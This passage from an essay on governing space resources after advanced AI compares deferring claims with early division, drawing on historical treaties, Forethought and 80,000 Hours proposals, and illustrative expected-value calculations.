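Participants in a negotiation could bargain for those who can't take part. For example, a group that cares about animals and holds 40% of the resources could give up five percentage points in return for a ban on factory farming in everyone else's share. This would work best if the others cared little about keeping factory farming. But the animals' protection would depend on how many people cared about them and what else those people wanted to bargain for.

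Deferral is somewhat safer here as well, because people could use the time to find out which AI systems are conscious before dividing up the places where those systems might live. But waiting does not by itself give anyone a vote. The Antarctic claims have been frozen for more than sixty years, and most countries still have no vote on how Antarctica is governed.

### States carried values too

A defender of the analogy could reply that states' territorial disputes have never been only about land. The two sides in the American West disagreed about slavery, and the rulers who divided the Atlantic relied on the pope's authority over non-Christian lands. Groups with different values would also have the same incentive to bargain as states, since a group that might lose everything in a race has good reason to accept a guaranteed share. Wiblin thinks that even a civilisation that objected to another's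 way of life could probably change it with fewer resources through negotiation or trade than through war.

Groups with different values may have even more to trade than states did. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish values that have diminishing returns to resources from values that do not. People who mainly want comfortable lives on Earth could let others have distant galaxies while giving up almost nothing they want, whereas Spain and Portugal both wanted the same cloves. But two groups that each wanted as many galaxies as possible would have no such easy bargain.

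80,000 Hours suggests that countries may also concede distant gains fairly easily, because any one country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive until the gains arrive. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this may not hold in practice. The argument would also apply less to people who care as much about the distant future as about the present.

The reply holds for negotiations among several parties of roughly similar strength, which would still have to worry about vague boundaries, powerful outsiders and races to settle before a decision. It is much weaker on how long the resulting division would last. Earlier divisions usually ended because a party changed its mind or could not defend its share, and both might become rare. The reply also does not settle who belongs to each party, a question that did not arise when Charles V sold his claim to the Spice Islands.

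## Should the future be divided early or left undecided?

People who favour delay expect humanity to make wiser decisions about space after a few decades of advanced AI. Those who favour early agreement think rivals will share only while each still fears losing. Both could be right, in which case the choice depends largely on whether the decision can be kept open that long.

### MacAskill's case for waiting

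In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill proposes delaying large-scale mining and settlement in space. Governments could ban ownership of certain resources or require international approval before anyone uses them. The restrictions could start only when needed, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

A threshold of 1% is clearer than the Moon Agreement's condition that mining be "about to become feasible", but it could be reached too early or too late. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and cites a forecast of more than $1 trillion by 2040. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so satellites alone might reach the threshold before anybody had mined anything. But if off-world industry doubled every six months, it would grow from 1% of the present world economy to 100% in a little over three years, much less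 than the nine years governments needed to negotiate the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

MacAskill credits the philosopher Toby Ord with a more modest idea, which is to include a clause in any new space law that makes travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance. However, Russia's oil surveys in Antarctica show how hard it is to police an exception for science, and the same probe could be used to study a star system or to settle it.

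MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. The limit could instead be a certain amount of computation, since AI systems might do a great deal of thinking in one year. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill notes that this reasoning would fail if people never died.

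His example of a successful temporary agreement is Intelsat, but he concedes that groups might spend huge amounts competing for influence before each renewal. In Kansas, competition to influence a pending decision led to fraud and killings. Expiry dates therefore seem better suited to rules about who may launch probes or vote than to the ownership of settled places, which are much harder to hand back.

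MacAskill does not expect the world to choose delay. He thinks the rule in practice is reasonably likely to be "seizers keepers", under which whoever grabs a resource first holds it indefinitely.

### The treaty of 1494 as a warning

Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage. Some people who worry about AI take this as a warning, because governments might have to make much larger decisions even faster and with equally poor information. They suggest first agreeing on which outcomes to rule out, such as dictators who never die, a single stagnant culture everywhere, or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering.

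The warning is only partly fair to the negotiators of 1494. Their ignorance left the far side of the globe undecided, which led to fighting over the Spice Islands. But John II was preparing a fleet in 1493, so waiting was dangerous too. Ignorance also made the bargain easier, because both sides would have had much more to argue about if they had known about Brazil and the route to the Spice Islands.

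Ruling out bad outcomes has a better record. Governments have agreed to keep military bases out of Antarctica, nuclear weapons out of orbit and national sovereignty off the Moon. In each case, the strongest countries had more to fear from a rival doing this than to gain from doing it themselves.

A list of forbidden outcomes drafted in the 1780s would have left out slavery, the worst practice in the country, because powerful people profited from it. Congress could agree then to ban slavery only north of the Ohio. A list drafted today could have a similar gap. MacAskill expects AI companies to train their systems not to argue for their own rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. If those systems can suffer, companies may resist the protections the systems need most.

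### Bargaining before anyone has won

RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022) recommends writing space rules using a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people must agree on rules before they know how the rules will affect them. For space, this ignorance is partly real, because nobody knows which country or company will lead.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example of how much rivals could gain by agreeing to a split before they know who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of winning 10,000 units of resources, and the loser gets 1 unit. Each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each country would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 ×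 1), while an even split would give it 5,000.

As one side pulls ahead, it has less reason to share. The same assumptions give these limits:

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Most the other side could get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |
| 80% | 16% | 84% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

Some deal is possible at any of these odds, but the leader would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed about 92%.

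The example depends heavily on how much each side values extra resources. A group that valued the last galaxy as much as the first would consider a 50% chance of getting everything about as good as a guaranteed half. It would have little reason to make a deal unless it wanted to avoid the losses from a fight.

Some precedents support the argument. The superpowers agreed not to claim sovereignty over the Moon in 1967, when neither could be sure of landing there first. The Treaty of Zaragoza also depended on uncertainty, because Portugal would have had no reason to pay for the Spice Islands if it could have proved they were on its side of the line. But Intelsat showed that the parties do not have to be evenly matched.

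Forethought extends the argument to moral disagreements. Suppose Annie cares greatly about doing good if there are objective moral facts, while Adam's goals do not depend on whether there are. They could agree that Adam will pay Annie if a trusted AI system later concludes that such facts exist, and that Annie will pay Adam if it concludes that they do not. Each would then have more resources in the situation where those resources matter most to them. Once the answer is known, whoever would have to pay has no reason to make the deal.

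### Would the winner keep the bargain?

A fair deal is easier to reach than to keep. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier promises. In the American West, for example, Congress broke its 1787 promise not to take Native nations' land without their consent and its 1820 promise to keep slavery out of the northern plains "forever".

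One answer is for rivals to grow at the same rate, so that neither can win by breaking the agreement once. Each would watch the other and respond to small violations. Congress tried something similar by balancing free and slave states in the Senate, but the balance lasted only until California joined the Union. AI could upset a balance even faster, particularly if one side could build the decisive technology in secret. Treaties enforced by AI might solve this problem, but nobody has built a system that could enforce one.

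People might also sell their shares before understanding what the shares were worth. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. People who had sold badly could still recover by earning money, but *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* points out that this route would disappear if AI made human work unnecessary.

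Forethought suggests several protections, including a test of whether people understand the deal, a way to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made, and a cap on how much of their eventual share people may commit, say 10%. The cap seems the most practical, because applying it doesn't require judging anyone's wisdom.

### Are distant stakes easier to give up?

Fin Moorhouse argues in his 80,000 Hours profile that countries will concede distant gains fairly easily because they may not exist to enjoy them. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 0.5% chance of disappearing each year and humanity has a 0.01% chance. A benefit of 100 that arrives in a thousand years is then worth about 90 to humanity but less than 1 to the country. Moorhouse adds that a government could use votes on such matters to show goodwill while giving up little.

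The seabed negotiations fit this argument quite well. Industrial countries fought hard over the rules when they thought mining was close, and most of them settled in 1994, when mining looked decades away. But the settlement was also much better for them, so distance was only part of the reason. The Moon Agreement is a clearer counterexample, because the main space powers refused to promise to share the benefits of mining the Moon even though it was a remote prospect in 1979. This evidence suggests that governments are more willing to give up a distant chance to own something than to accept a distant duty to share it.

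Fast progress in AI would weaken Moorhouse's argument for nearby resources. If the benefit arrived in 20 years, the hypothetical country would value it at about 90, much as humanity would. Other galaxies would still be millions of years away, so countries might keep making concessions about them long after they had begun to fight over asteroids.

A concession that requires no sacrifice may not last, though, as the repeal of the Missouri Compromise line showed. Moorhouse also warns that later decisions could erase the effects of early work on space governance.

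### How safe does a postponement have to be?

A simple calculation helps to compare the two approaches. Its numbers are purely illustrative. Let a division now be worth 1, a later and wiser settlement 1.5, and a deferral that collapses 0.4. If p is the chance that the deferral survives until the later settlement, deferral is better when:

1.5p + 0.4(1 − p) > 1

This simplifies to 1.1p > 0.6, so the deferral needs a survival chance of about 55%. Over 50 years, that allows a failure risk of about 1.2% a year.

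The division might also fail. If it has an 80% chance of holding and is worth 0.4 when it fails, its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Deferral then breaks even at a survival chance of only 0.48/1.1, or about 44%. The table shows the effect of other changes, each made separately to the first calculation.

| Assumption | Survival chance needed | Yearly failure risk allowed over 50 years |
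| --- | --- | --- |
| First calculation | 55% | 1.2% |
| Early division holds with 80% probability | 44% | 1.6% |
| Later settlement is worth only 1.2 | 75% | 0.6% |
| Half of surviving deferrals end in a settlement worth only 1 | 71% | 0.7% |
| Collapsed deferral is worth only 0.1 | 64% | 0.9% |

Historical evidence is most useful for estimating how often arrangements fail, but even there it is limited. The freeze in Antarctica has lasted 65 years and the ban on sovereignty in space 59, a combined 124 years without a collapse. If the true risk were 1.2% a year, the chance of such a record would still be 22%. At 2% a year, which would be too risky in the first calculation, the chance would be 8%. These arrangements also lasted while nobody could make money from mining in either place.

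The risk probably varies from year to year. A deferral could face no risk for 44 years and then a 10% risk in each of the last six, after someone opened a profitable mine. It would have a 53% chance of surviving, slightly less than the 55% it needs. The Missouri line followed roughly this pattern.

The 80% figure for early division may be too high. Of the three divisions in the Atlantic world and the American West, only the ban on slavery north of the Ohio clearly held. Three famous cases are a poor basis for an estimate, but if one division in three held, deferral would need only an 18% chance of survival to match early division.

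Historical precedents provide very little evidence on whether a later settlement would be worth 1.5. Later generations rejected slavery and recognised native title in Australia, which suggests that waiting can improve moral judgement. These cases don't show how large the improvement would be, or that it would happen again if people used AI to lock in their present beliefs. The value of 0.4 for a collapsed deferral is also a guess. The United States eventually abolished slavery after popular sovereignty failed in Kansas, but the winners of a race to the stars might be impossible to remove.

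The values also differ from group to group. An early division might be worth only 0.2 to a group it leaves out, so that group would prefer even a deferral that was certain to collapse, which is worth 0.4. Negotiators of an early division therefore have a practical reason to include as many groups as possible.

### A ban on claims with a date for review

The two approaches can be combined. Governments could ban all claims beyond the solar system, agree, as in Antarctica, that nothing done in the meantime strengthens anyone's position, and set a year for a conference. In a staged version that Forethought describes, the first agreement covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and commits the parties to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. Forethought suggests that providing for a review after 30 years may have made the Antarctic Treaty possible. No country has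 ever asked for the review, but the right to one may have reassured governments.

The main problem is that one party may be far stronger by the review date. If the leader's chance of winning outright had risen from 50% to 99%, the others could expect at most 9% in the example above, and they would have lost the benefit of bargaining early. They would expect this and might race to be strong when the talks opened. The parties could fix the conference's voting rules in advance, but doing so would already divide some of the power over the result.

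They would also have to decide whether the ban lapses or continues if the conference fails. A lapse would give the best-prepared country a reason to block agreement, while continuing the ban would give that reason to anyone who benefits from it. Continuing the ban seems safer, because a lapse could start a race that nobody can undo.

### Minimum shares with the rest postponed

Alternatively, the parties could guarantee everyone a small share now and leave the rest for later. Even a very small guarantee could make losing much less frightening. Suppose each country in the 10,000-unit example is guaranteed 100 units, or 1%, and the winner takes everything else. Each country then has an even chance of getting 9,900 units or 100, which it values as much as a guaranteed 995. Without the minimum, it valued the gamble at only 100 units. A 5% minimum would raise the gamble's value to about 2,180.

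The reserved satellite positions and the reserved areas of the seabed are precedents for this approach. A small share would also be easier to agree on than a complete division, and it would leave most of the resources for a wiser decision later.

But a guaranteed minimum share does little for a group that cannot use or defend it. Developing countries have not mined the areas of seabed reserved for them, and companies have now applied to the United States for parts of those areas. The groups that most need such a share are also the least able to defend it. The parties would still have to decide who counts as a group, one of the questions that deferral was supposed to postpone.

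### Minimum rules and local self-government

A third design would postpone settlement until people had agreed on a few universal rules, and then let each settlement govern itself. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an AI system powerful enough to enforce those rules wherever it landed. The rules would forbid seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an enormous scale, or doing anything that might destroy the universe, if that is physically possible. The system would also stop new probes from leaving without a copy of itself.

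Enforcement would have to be local because news of a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. The design also deals with the problem that defeated the Missouri line. A group that considers a practice wrong everywhere could accept a division more easily if the rules banned that practice in every share.

However, the parties would first need to agree on the ban, and slaveholders would never have accepted one that covered slavery. A bad set of rules could also last forever, and a flaw shared by every copy could endanger every settlement at once. Using different designs would reduce that danger, but if ten designs each had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be nearly 10%. A single settlement that escaped control might be enough to cause a disaster. The people who made the proposal say they would probably oppose it without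 strong guarantees that the system would enforce only the agreed rules.
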